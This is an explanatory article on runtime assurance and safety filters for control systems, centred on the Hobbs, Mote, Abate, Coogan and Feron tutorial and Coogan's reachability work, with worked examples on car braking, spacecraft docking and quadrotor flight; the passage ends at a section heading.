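# Samuel Coogan on runtime assurance and safety filters for complex control systems

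## What runtime assurance is and when to use it

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe when nobody has been able to prove that its controller is safe. A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine, checks each command while the machine runs, and changes any unsafe command before it takes effect. The controller may be a human pilot, a complex program or a neural network. Engineers use the method in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms, often under other names such as emergency braking or active collision avoidance.

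One such filter saved an F-16 and its pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot, whom AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes as a foreign national training with the Arizona Air National Guard, lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up" sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on these jets for less than two years, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings and radio calls could only help a conscious pilot. Runtime assurance differs from an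 alarm in that it can change the command itself, as the recovery system did here.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this rescue. The article is a tutorial on the whole method and appeared in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* in 2023. Its five authors are Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who led the work, Mark Mote of the start-up Pytheia, Matthew Abate and Samuel Coogan of Georgia Tech, and Eric Feron of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon) reports that peer review alone took about two years and that the authors meant the article as the outline of a future textbook.

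Coogan is the fourth of the article's five authors, and its general positions belong to all of them. His influence is clearest in its treatment of disturbances, which draws heavily on papers he wrote with Abate, a doctoral student he and Feron supervised. Coogan (2021) presented the same line of work under his name alone in *Formal Assurances for Autonomous Systems from Fast Reachability*, a plenary lecture to the American Control Conference. The lecture covered quick ways to bound where a machine could end up, including an application to safe quadrotor flight. In Georgia Tech's *An Interview with Sam Coogan* (2020), he said he aimed to make large autonomous systems, especially transport systems, "behave as the system designer intended". His published position concerns control systems, not AI safety in general.

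### Where the filter sits

In an ordinary feedback loop, the controller reads the state of the machine, which control engineers call the plant, and computes an input. For an aircraft, the state includes position, speed and attitude, and the input might be a throttle setting. The input changes the plant's state, and the controller reads the new state.

Runtime assurance divides control between a primary controller and a filter. The primary controller pursues the task and produces a desired input, u_des. The filter receives u_des and the current state, x, and sends an actual input, u_act, to the plant. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter must first keep the state within the safety constraints and then, as far as that allows, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. When u_des is safe, u_act equals u_des. Some filters replace an unsafe input with the command of a ready-made backup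 controller, as on the F-16, and others adjust it only as much as safety requires.

Runtime assurance is defined partly by its position in the control loop. A reference governor, a related device, changes the instruction that goes into the controller, for example from "hold 100 km/h" to "hold 80 km/h". Under this definition, it is not runtime assurance because it does not modify the controller's output.

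The split also explains why engineers need not repeat the filter's safety proof when they change the primary controller. The filter is a function of x and u_des. To prove it safe, one shows that from every state in a certain region, and for every value that u_des could take, the resulting u_act keeps the machine in that region. The proof runs over all desired inputs, sensible or mad, so it already covers any controller that might produce them. If someone retrains a neural network, the stream of desired inputs changes, but the network never appeared in the proof. The proof also tends to be easier than one for the primary controller, since it can ignore fuel economy, punctuality and everything else that makes up good performance. (Changing the plant is another matter. Weaker brakes, a heavier payload or a new no-go zone alter the model or the constraints, and then someone has to check the argument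 again.)

Runtime assurance is useful at the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. Its operators could hardly verify every program, and requiring users to prove their code correct would deter most of them. So the operators treat each program as a black box and run it behind a filter that prevents collisions.

Showing that a complex controller is safe without a filter is even harder in commercial aviation. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard under which a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years in the air to log that many hours, so flight testing alone can't show that a complex controller meets the standard. A safety argument is also needed, and it is usually easier to make one for a filter than for the controller.

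### The constraint set and the safe set

The proof depends on picking the right region of states. The constraint set, meaning all states that break no safety rule at this moment, is too large because it includes states from which a violation is unavoidable. Engineers write each rule as an inequality on the state. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the constraint set contains every combination of positions and velocities in which the separation is 30 metres or more, because the rule does not limit velocity. A wingman at 31 metres is therefore in the constraint set, but he may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend before the separation falls below 30 metres.

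Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but even braking at one g, it would need more than 300 feet to stop. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the controls can keep the system there forever, so it excludes states like this one.

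One can work out the car's safe set exactly. Let x₁ be the car's position, with the wall at 0 and the car on the negative side, so the distance to the wall is −x₁. Let x₂ be the car's speed towards the wall and u its acceleration, which the engine and brakes limit to between −1 and 1. The safety rule is −x₁ ≥ 0, which means the car may touch the wall but not pass it.

Under full braking, u = −1, the speed drops by one unit in each unit of time, so the car stops after x₂ units of time. Its average speed meanwhile is x₂/2, and it therefore covers a distance of x₂²/2. The car stops in time if that distance is no greater than −x₁. Rearranged, the condition is

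−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

This inequality describes the safe set whenever x₂ is above 0. If the car is standing still or backing away, it only has to be on the correct side of the wall. Two units from the wall, the highest safe speed is 2. A car there at speed 3 needs 4.5 units to stop, so a crash is inevitable even though it hasn't happened yet.

A set is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. The constraint set is not forward invariant, because a car that reaches the wall with any forward speed crosses the boundary. The safe set is, provided the car brakes in time. If h is the left side of the inequality, it changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u) as the car moves forward. Under full braking this rate is zero, so a car that starts with h ≥ 0 still has h ≥ 0 when it stops. Any other input makes h fall while the car is moving forward. On the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, full braking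 is therefore the only input that keeps a forward-moving car in the set. Deep inside the set, any input is acceptable for a while.

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the machine and its controller. If the emergency controller brakes at only half strength, the stopping distance doubles to x₂², and the highest speed at which it can stop a car two units away before it hits the wall drops from 2 to about 1.4. Hobbs and colleagues let a designer use any forward invariant part of the constraint set, and the inequality above gives the largest one possible for this car. A filter built on a smaller set is still safe, but it will interfere earlier than necessary. Finding the largest set takes a few lines of algebra when there are two state variables, but it may be impractical to compute for an aircraft, and much of the work in designing a filter goes into finding ways around that problem.

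### How far the guarantee reaches

Hobbs and colleagues claim that a filter whose output is always verifiably safe guarantees the safety of the entire system, for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". In Castrejon's account, Mote says more bluntly that "we have to know nothing about what's actually at the core".

The theorem is correct as long as the system starts inside the safe set. But it applies to a model, and the paper states that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. For example, a car moving at speed 2, two units from the wall, is exactly on the edge of the safe set. If the road is wet and full braking gives half the deceleration in the model, the filter works as designed and brakes when the proof prescribes, but the car still hits the wall at a speed of about 1.4, roughly 70 per cent of its initial speed.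 Engineers can include bounded disturbances in the model, which usually makes the safe set smaller, but the guarantee then holds only if the real disturbances stay within those bounds.

The paper also cautions that a filter should increase confidence in safety, but is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee holds regardless of what the primary controller does, but only if the model is accurate. The wet road example suggests that the controller's quality should therefore still matter to someone deciding whether to sit in the car. A decent primary controller seldom brings the car near the edge of the safe set, so an error in the model seldom causes harm. A bad one may repeatedly drive toward the wall, and every approach then relies on the model where there is no margin for error.

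A system can also be safe without doing its job. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety, which is freedom from harm, from reliability, which is consistent performance without errors and failures. A filter that kept the car at rest forever would satisfy the inequality, but the car would never reach its destination.

### When a filter is worth having

Coogan and his coauthors tell designers to ask first whether a simple controller could meet the requirements. If it could, or if ordinary simulation and testing give adequate confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, then designers should not add a filter. Designers should also ask whether the system is safety-critical or mission-critical, since otherwise a filter may be a needless complication. Coogan and his coauthors say only that a filter "may be appropriate" for a critical system whose task demands a complex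 or neural-network controller that nobody can certify by simulation, testing or exhaustive analysis.

They are cautious because a filter makes the system more expensive and more complex, and it adds hardware and software that can fail. It can also increase the testing and evidence that certification requires. Where security is a concern, it gives an intruder more places to break in.

The filter needs certification evidence of its own, but it is generally easier to verify than the primary controller. The item about certification is therefore consistent with the same authors' description of runtime assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. The filter is worth adding if its evidence replaces evidence about the primary controller that no one can produce. If the primary controller could have passed on its own, the filter only adds paperwork and parts. So it makes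 sense to settle whether the primary controller is verifiable before designing a filter.

The case for runtime assurance is clear for a human pilot, since nobody can exhaustively verify a person, but it is less settled for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees, but Coogan has also worked on verifying such controllers directly. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Contraction-guided safety and reachability analysis of neural network controlled systems*, he treated the network and the machine it controls as a single system and computed boxes that contain every state the pair could reach. If the boxes contain no unsafe states for as long as the machine has to operate, a designer may not need a filter.

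Such a result covers only the network used in the calculation, though, and retraining the network means repeating the calculation. A filter has a clearer advantage when the controller keeps changing. Driver assistance that learns is a plausible example. In *Learning-Enabled Assistive Driving (LEAD)*, Tsiotras, Coogan and Gombolay (2024) seek formal assurances for it during training as well as on the road.

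## Choosing a backup controller and a way to intervene

The designer of a safety filter must choose how it identifies safe states and how it responds to unsafe inputs. An explicit filter uses a safe set computed before the machine runs. An implicit filter simulates the backup controller while the machine runs and checks where the machine would end up. When an input is unsafe, a Simplex filter switches fully to the backup controller, while an active set invariance filter (ASIF) changes the input as little as safety allows. The two choices are largely independent, so there are four types of filter. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is an implicit Simplex filter.

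### Computing the safe set or simulating the backup

The stopping-distance inequality for the car explicitly defines a safe set, so checking a state against it takes one line of arithmetic. But according to *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), the standard numerical method for finding the largest safe set is limited to about six state variables, because the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with their number. Faster methods often find a much smaller set.

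An implicit filter needs only a backup controller and a backup set, which is a small set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system forever. The filter simulates the backup controller from a given state for a fixed time, and counts that state as safe if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set. For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the backup set contains every state in which the car is on the right side of the wall and either stopped or backing away.

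Designers usually find backup sets from what they know about the machine. A car can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, but it can fly a loiter circle indefinitely. A spacecraft visiting another can follow a closed orbit around it without using fuel. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a single resting point or orbit has no volume, so the slightest disturbance pushes the machine off it. They advise designers to show that the backup controller brings the machine back, or to find a larger invariant region around the point or orbit.

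A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation. Suppose the car's filter simulates ten steps of 0.1 time units each. Full braking removes one unit of speed over those ten steps, so the filter can't confirm any state with a speed above 1, however far away the wall is. If the designer adds to the backup set every state in the safe set with a speed of up to 0.5, the same ten steps suffice for speeds up to 1.5. If the backup set is the entire safe set, the filter doesn't have to simulate anything and becomes explicit.

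A larger backup set takes more mathematical work beforehand, while a longer simulation takes more onboard computing and is more sensitive to noise and model error. But an implicit filter adapts more easily when the surroundings change, because a new obstacle only changes the simulation. The simulation checks the path only at discrete instants, so the designer needs small time steps or a safety margin to rule out a violation between them.

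The backup controller also affects how often the filter intervenes. Hsu and colleagues point out that a poor one forces early interventions, since the filter must act while that controller can still reach safety. One remedy is to have several backup manoeuvres, so the filter can wait until only one still works and then fly it. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has a single manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine.

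### Switching with a Simplex filter

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for the Simplex design. At each update, the filter predicts the state that the desired input would produce one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the input on. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's input. The machine never leaves the safe set because the filter accepts only inputs that keep it there, and the backup controller keeps it there the rest of the time.

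Many designers add a buffer, so that the backup takes over when h, the left side of the safe set's inequality, falls to a small positive value ε. In the preprint by Hobbs and colleagues, conditions (23) and (24) have the switching logic backwards. As printed, (23) activates the backup when h is at least ε, deep inside the safe set, and leaves the primary controller in charge at the edge. It should activate the backup when h is at or below ε, and (24), the implicit condition, should do so when any point of the simulated path fails its test. The step-by-step algorithms later in the article give the correct logic.

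The car example shows how the switch behaves. Hobbs and colleagues start the car at rest at x₁ = −1.75, with ten updates per second and a primary controller that always commands full thrust towards the wall (u = 1). The following figures are calculated from their equations, with no buffer.

After n steps of full thrust, the speed is 0.1n and the position is −1.75 + 0.005n². The filter allows 13 steps, which bring the car to x₁ = −0.905 at speed 1.3, where h = 0.12. A fourteenth step would make h equal to −0.42, so at 1.3 s the filter switches to full braking. h stays at 0.12 while the car brakes. By 2.4 s the speed is down to 0.2, and the filter allows another step of full thrust because it would leave h at 0.02, which is still safe.

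Then it has to brake again, for three steps. It accepts thrust, brakes once more, and soon settles into a cycle of two steps of full thrust and two of full braking, within 0.01 units of the wall. The car is safe throughout, but in a real machine this rapid switching, which engineers call chatter, wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant.

This happens because the filter is unlatched, so it returns control as soon as the desired input passes the test. A latched filter holds the backup until a separate release condition is met. If that condition were a standstill, the car would brake without interruption and stop at 2.6 s, 0.06 units from the wall. The primary controller would then drive it toward the wall again, so a latch with a weak release condition only slows the cycle. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and other systems wait for a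 human to reset them.

### Adjusting the input with an ASIF

An ASIF avoids the hard switch by solving a small optimisation problem at each update:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the inputs u that the actuators allow, subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the input u, and the inequality is the barrier constraint. The function α is strictly increasing and is zero at zero. On the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the constraint keeps h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than α(h). If the input enters the equations of motion linearly, so that the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Dunlap and colleagues take their barrier constraints partly from a 2019 survey, *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications*, which Coogan wrote with five others.

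For the car moving forward, the constraint is −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0, or

u ≤ −1 + α(h)/(2x₂).

With the same start as before, h = 3.5 − 2t² after t seconds of full thrust. The limit on u drops below 1 once α(h) is less than 4x₂, which happens at about 0.66 s if α(h) = h and at about 1.23 s if α(h) = 10h. With ten updates per second, the first correction comes at the next update. With α(h) = h, the filter reduces the thrust from 1 to 0.8 at 0.7 s. With α(h) = 10h, it cuts the thrust from 1 to −0.54 at 1.3 s, when the Simplex filter also brakes. The choice of α thus lets a designer make the correction earlier and more gradual or later and more abrupt.

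α cannot be arbitrarily steep, because the barrier constraint assumes that the input can change continuously. With α(h) = 20h and ten updates per second, the filter would set u to about −0.08 at 1.3 s and hold it for a tenth of a second. By the end of that interval, h would be −0.12 and a crash would be unavoidable. A faster update rate or a gentler α fixes this, but the designer has to check the two together.

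The program also needs a solution at every state in the safe set. For the car it always has one, because full braking makes the first term of the constraint zero and α(h) is never negative in that set. The distance to the wall, −x₁, would not work in place of h. Its rate of change is −x₂, which doesn't contain u, so the constraint couldn't determine which controls to use. More elaborate barrier functions handle such cases.

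An implicit ASIF works without a formula for the safe set. It simulates the backup controller, calculates how each point on the simulated path would move if the current state changed slightly, and applies a barrier constraint at each point. It also requires the final point to stay in the backup set. These calculations require a smooth backup controller, so designers replace hard limits on the input with smooth curves. The filter then sends the machine the input that solves the optimization program with these constraints.

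### Using a backup controller that nobody has verified

Many Simplex designs rely on a proof that the backup controller is safe, but an implicit filter doesn't need one if it stores the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) worked out this approach in detail in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

At each update, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller completes the plan by adding a sequence of commands, ending with one that the machine can repeat forever. A checker then simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the primary controller's command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker discards it and the machine continues with the stored plan. As long as the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, whatever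 commands the two controllers propose. The proof assumes a correct checker and an accurate model.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with compressed neural networks from a collision-avoidance system as the backup. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft with the checker came no closer than 1,500.5 feet. In a four-aircraft case that was safe either way, the minimum separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the checker, so the aircraft with the checker strayed less from their intended routes.

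### When two safety boundaries conflict

A machine usually has several safety rules, and an action that satisfies one may break another. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this in aircraft. The first keeps a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each rule and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Each part is easier to verify, but an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may cross into a no-fly zone. The second uses an integrated system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying all the rules at once. It can find better solutions, but it costs far more and takes longer to develop.

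An ASIF can put all its barrier constraints into one program, but the constraints can still conflict. Suppose a car has a wall ahead and a truck close behind. One constraint may require u ≤ −0.5 and the other u ≥ 0. An input can satisfy either constraint, but not both. The feasibility condition given by Hobbs and colleagues tests each constraint separately, so it is too weak to guarantee a solution when there are several. The designer has to show that one input can satisfy all of them together. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the program finds no solution.

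Coogan has worked on this problem outside the tutorial. Dunlap and colleagues cite a 2019 paper he wrote with Squires, Egerstedt and others on combining safety constraints for fixed-wing aircraft with limited communications.

### The four types compared on a docking task

Dunlap and colleagues, including Hobbs and Mote, ran all four types on the same simulated task. A 12 kg spacecraft with one newton of thrust along each axis approached another from 9.85 km away. It had to obey a fixed speed limit in each direction and another limit that tightened as it got closer. The primary controller was aggressive and ignored both limits. The implicit filters used a backup controller that steers to a fuel-free parking orbit. Computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

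| Filter | Computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Explicit ASIF | 3.25 | Intervened before the limit |
| Implicit Simplex | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit ASIF | 13.33 | Looked identical to the explicit ASIF |

All four filters kept the spacecraft safe. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever someone can define the safe set. They prefer switching when processing power is limited. They prefer optimisation for physical tests and operational use because it interferes less and handles several constraints better.

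The task favoured the explicit filters, though. With the chosen thrust and speed limits, the safe set was the same as the constraint set, so nobody had to do the difficult work of finding a smaller one. The implicit filters simulated only five seconds ahead, in which time the thrusters can change the speed along each axis by about 0.4 metres per second, and a longer simulation would have taken more computation. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to other machines, but the ranking makes sense because simulating a path takes more computation than evaluating a formula.

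### Whether the filters are too cautious

In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) call existing designs "overly conservative" and say that some are unsafe. Hobbs co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes from an insider.

Their safety objection is to filters that check only whether the primary controller is about to break a rule. Such a filter may switch to the backup too late for it to help. The objection doesn't apply to the Simplex filter described above, which checks whether the system's state is in the safe set.

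The objection about caution does apply to a Simplex filter. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine with a home state and an outer state. The primary controller safely moves the machine back and forth between them forever. The backup controller can hold the machine in the home state but would crash it from the outer state. The filter therefore never lets the primary controller move the machine out of the home state.

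As a remedy, they trained a neural network to decide when to switch, with a large penalty for breaking a safety rule. In a cruise-control test, it left the primary controller in charge 54 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a filter based on reachable sets. In an aircraft test, the figures were 89 and 65 per cent. The reachable-set filter left the primary controller in charge more often in tests with a ground obstacle (78 against 53 per cent) and with a fleet of four followers (54 against 47). The learned filter had no failures in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. But the safety proof covers the best possible switching rule for a finite model, and training may not find that rule, so the evidence that the network is safe comes from the tests.

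There is also evidence that switching filters need not act very early. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, published in *IEEE Access* in 2025, uses a barrier function to derive switching conditions that take little computation, and tests them on small power grids run by neural networks. When the primary controller was unsafe, the filter switched on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. This result does not show whether the filter also interrupts controllers that would have stayed safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that such conditions become conservative when the underlying barrier function is restrictive. It describes a general trade-off in which online calculation makes a filter less cautious but takes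 more computing time than using sets fixed in advance.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to when the filter checks the backup. Most implicit filters test whether the backup would work now or one step from now. A method called gatekeeper instead searches for the latest time at which switching from the primary controller to the backup would work. In the example from Miller and colleagues, gatekeeper would let the machine go out and come back, because the backup works once the machine has returned.

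Kim and colleagues compared three filters on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup controller moved the robot into a side pocket to avoid it. An implicit ASIF left the primary controller's input unchanged 28.8 per cent of the time, and a filter much like the implicit Simplex did so 55.3 per cent of the time. With either of these filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the input unchanged 87.5 per cent of the time, and the robot reached the goal. Gatekeeper's search took about 11 milliseconds per update, or 1.3 when run in parallel, which matched the faster of the other two filters.

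The results are averages over only five runs. Gatekeeper still depends on a good backup and an accurate model, and it also has to predict what the primary controller will do, up to ten seconds ahead in this test. That is possible for a fixed control law like the one in the hallway, but much harder for a human pilot or a network that is still learning.

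## Computing reachable sets while the system runs

The implicit filters described so far mostly simulate the backup controller once and assume that the real system will behave as simulated. As on the wet road, the car can then crash even though the filter works as designed. For example, a car two units from the wall at speed 1.95 stops in time in the simulation, but with a tailwind that adds 0.1 to its acceleration, it hits the wall at speed 0.45.

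The filter needs the reachable set, which is all the states the car could be in at a given time, whatever the wind does within its bounds. If that whole set stays clear of the wall and ends up inside the backup set, so does the real car. Simulating many random gusts wouldn't guarantee this, because the worst gust might not be among them.

Reachable sets usually take too long to compute in the control loop. Coogan (2020), in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, notes that exact or nearly exact sets are often unobtainable for systems with more than a few states, while a controller may have only milliseconds per update. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, engineers still commonly compute tight sets for nonlinear systems offline, and it is hard to guarantee that a small onboard computer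 will always finish computing them in time.

Coogan trades accuracy for speed by computing a box that contains the whole reachable set. The box gives a lowest and a highest value for each state variable. It may be larger than the reachable set, but if it contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set.

### Getting a box from one simulation

For the braking car, the box is easy to find. A stronger tailwind always makes the car faster, and more speed always brings it closer to the wall. The worst case is therefore a steady tailwind at full strength, and the best case is a steady headwind at full strength. Simulating both gives the two corners of the box. Allowing for winds of up to 0.1 lowers the highest safe speed from 2 to about 1.9 when the car is two units from the wall.

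Systems that preserve order in this way are called monotone. Most machines are not monotone, because raising one variable may push another up in some states and down in others. A mixed monotone system is one whose dynamics can be split into an increasing part and a decreasing part. Let the system be dx/dt = f(x, w), where each component of the disturbance w lies between the limits w⁻ and w⁺. The split takes the form of a decomposition function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ), which must meet these conditions:

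- It agrees with the real dynamics when its two halves match, so d(x, w, x, w) = f(x, w).
- Its i-th component never falls when w, or any part of x other than xᵢ, rises.
- No component ever rises when any part of x̂ or ŵ rises.

The embedding system then treats x as the lower corner of the box and x̂ as the upper corner:

dx/dt = d(x, w⁻, x̂, w⁺)

dx̂/dt = d(x̂, w⁺, x, w⁻)

The embedding system has twice as many states as the original system but no disturbance, because the disturbance's limits are built into its equations. Simulating it once gives a box containing the reachable states at each moment up to the chosen horizon.

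The box contains every possible trajectory because a trajectory could leave only through a face, and the conditions on d prevent this. On the face where xᵢ is lowest, they ensure that the face's velocity in the xᵢ direction is no greater than that of any state on it. The reverse holds on the upper faces.

### A worked example

Coogan illustrates the method with a system that has no disturbance but an uncertain starting point:

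dx₁/dt = x₂² + 2

dx₂/dt = x₁

Both variables start somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. He plots the resulting sets, and the figures below are calculated from his equations.

The difficulty is the term x₂², which falls as x₂ rises towards zero and grows again afterwards. The tightest decomposition function uses the smallest value that x₂² takes anywhere in the box for the lower corner, and the largest for the upper corner. While the box includes x₂ = 0, the smallest value is zero. The lower corner therefore follows dx₁/dt = 2, which gives

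x₁ = −0.5 + 2t and x₂ = −0.5 − 0.5t + t².

After one second the lower corner is at (1.5, 0). The upper corner always has the larger x₂ in absolute value, so it follows the original equations from (0.5, 0.5) and ends at about (4.22, 2.45). The box is therefore about [1.5, 4.22] × [0, 2.45].

A real trajectory reaches the upper corner, but none reaches the lower one. To end at x₁ = 1.5, a trajectory would have to start at x₁ = −0.5 and keep x₂ at zero for the whole second, which is impossible because x₂ changes whenever x₁ is not zero. The trajectory that starts at (−0.5, −0.5) ends at about (1.68, 0.12).

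Most of the excess area comes from representing the reachable set as a box. In this system neither variable affects its own rate of change, so the flow preserves area, and the true reachable set still has an area of 1 after one second. The smallest box that contains this set has an area of about 6.3, and the computed box has an area of 6.7.

A poor decomposition function can make the computed range much wider. Coogan also gives a simpler function for this system, based on the steepest slope of x₂² between −5 and 5. After a quarter of a second, its range for x₁ is about 7.8 wide, compared with about 1.1 for the tight function.

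Abate, Dutreix and Coogan proved that every system with reasonably smooth dynamics has a tightest decomposition function. But finding it may require solving a difficult optimisation problem at every point, or using a formula whose number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. So in practice, designers construct a looser one from bounds on slopes or from what they know about the machine.

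### Putting the box inside a filter

The embedding idea is old, as Coogan acknowledges. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, used it to build an implicit ASIF that allows for disturbances. At each update, the filter takes the following steps:

1. It simulates the embedding system under the backup controller, starting with both corners at the current state. This gives a growing or shrinking box at each time up to a fixed horizon.
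2. It measures how deep each box lies in the backup set. The backup set contains the states where a function h is at least zero, so the depth is the smallest value of h anywhere in the box.
3. It picks the time at which the box lies deepest. If that depth, Ψ, is at least zero, the backup controller is certain to bring the machine into the backup set, whatever the disturbance.
4. It calculates how Ψ would change if the current state changed slightly, and finds the input closest to the desired one that satisfies the barrier constraint on Ψ.
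5. If no input satisfies the constraint, it applies the backup controller.

The second step is manageable because h is concave, so its smallest value over a box is always at a corner. The smallest of several values has kinks, however, and the barrier constraint needs a derivative. Abate and Coogan therefore replace the minimum with a smooth formula,

−(1/p) log Σ exp(−p h(z)),

where the sum runs over all corners z. The result is always slightly below the true minimum, by at most (n/p) log 2 for n state variables. In their example, with five variables and p = 1,000, the error is at most 0.0035.

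The fifth step is needed because of that small error. Even under the backup controller, the smoothed Ψ can decrease slightly, so the optimisation program may have no solution near the edge. But whenever the smoothed Ψ is at least zero, the true depth is positive, and switching to the backup is safe.

The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the bounds on the disturbance, describes the backup set with a concave function, and has a decomposition function for the machine under its backup controller. The filter also needs the exact current state. Finally, every state from which the backup controller reaches the backup set within the horizon must be safe. The designer checks this condition beforehand, because the filter checks only whether the box reaches the backup set, not whether it passes through unsafe states on the way. A longer horizon gives the primary controller more freedom but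 makes this condition harder to meet.

Abate and Coogan tested the filter in a simulation of three vehicles in a line. The five states were the three speeds and the two gaps, and both gaps had to stay below 8 units. They ignored collisions, so vehicles could pass through one another. The backup controller pulled the vehicles together like springs, and disturbances of up to 0.1 acted on each acceleration. The filter let the vehicles leave the backup set, but only to states from which the backup controller could return them to it within one second.

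The implementation was far too slow for real use. Each optimisation took 0.54 seconds on average, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds. The optimisations ran on a general-purpose solver in MATLAB, so this average is a poor guide to how fast the method could be.

### Flying two quadrotors

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) made the filter fast enough to use in flight. They used two 700-gram quadrotors, each with a small onboard computer. The model had eight states: each drone's sideways speed, vertical speed and roll angle, plus the sideways and vertical distances between the drones.

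Simulating a backup manoeuvre is useful for quadrotors. An ordinary barrier constraint on the distance between them fails when a drone hovers level, because the drone has to roll before changing its thrust can move it sideways. The simulation includes the roll and the motion that follows.

Most of the time savings came from searching less. The time at which the box lies deepest changes little between updates, so the filter checks only nine candidate times, most of them close to the previous answer. A dedicated solver handles the optimisation in about half a millisecond. The whole calculation usually took between 2.5 and 3 milliseconds, fast enough for up to 250 updates a second, and the team ran it at 100.

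In the flight, the primary controller directed both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. Ψ fell from about 0.03 towards zero but stayed positive.

The flight shows that the calculation can run on a small drone, but it is weak evidence about how well the method handles disturbances. The assumed limit on sideways disturbance was 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared. A disturbance of that size would move a drone a quarter of a micrometre over the one-second horizon, and any draught in the room would exceed the limit. The drones also flew in a single vertical plane, and cameras around the room supplied their positions.

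Llanes and colleagues don't explain why they chose such small bounds. One possible reason is that a loose decomposition function makes the box grow quickly. Their function for the sine of the roll angle can triple the width of a small interval, whereas the sine itself never widens an interval. With a larger disturbance, the box might no longer fit in the backup set.

### The cost of adding states

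The embedding simulation scales well, since doubling the number of states in the machine only doubles the number in the embedding system. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and the filter evaluates h at each one, so every added state doubles the number of evaluations. The three vehicles needed 32 evaluations per box and the two quadrotors 256. A machine with 20 states would need more than a million. Llanes and colleagues name this growth as the method's main limitation. Disturbances add to the computation in a similar way, because the optimisation needs a constraint for each corner of their range, or 64 for the six disturbances on the quadrotors.

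*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) avoids both drawbacks by dropping the simulation. Its filter starts with a safe set whose faces are flat, such as a box. At each update, the filter uses the decomposition function to find the fastest the state could approach each face, and limits that rate with a barrier constraint. It needs one constraint per face, so a 20-dimensional box needs 40, however many disturbances there are.

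The filter also works when sensors give only a region that contains the state. It keeps the true state inside the safe set even when part of that region lies outside it. In a simulation with two state variables and an octagonal safe set, each optimisation took 2.9 milliseconds, within the 5-millisecond time step. As with any explicit filter, someone must find the safe set in advance and show that a suitable input exists everywhere in it.

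### Keeping a spacecraft from pointing the wrong way

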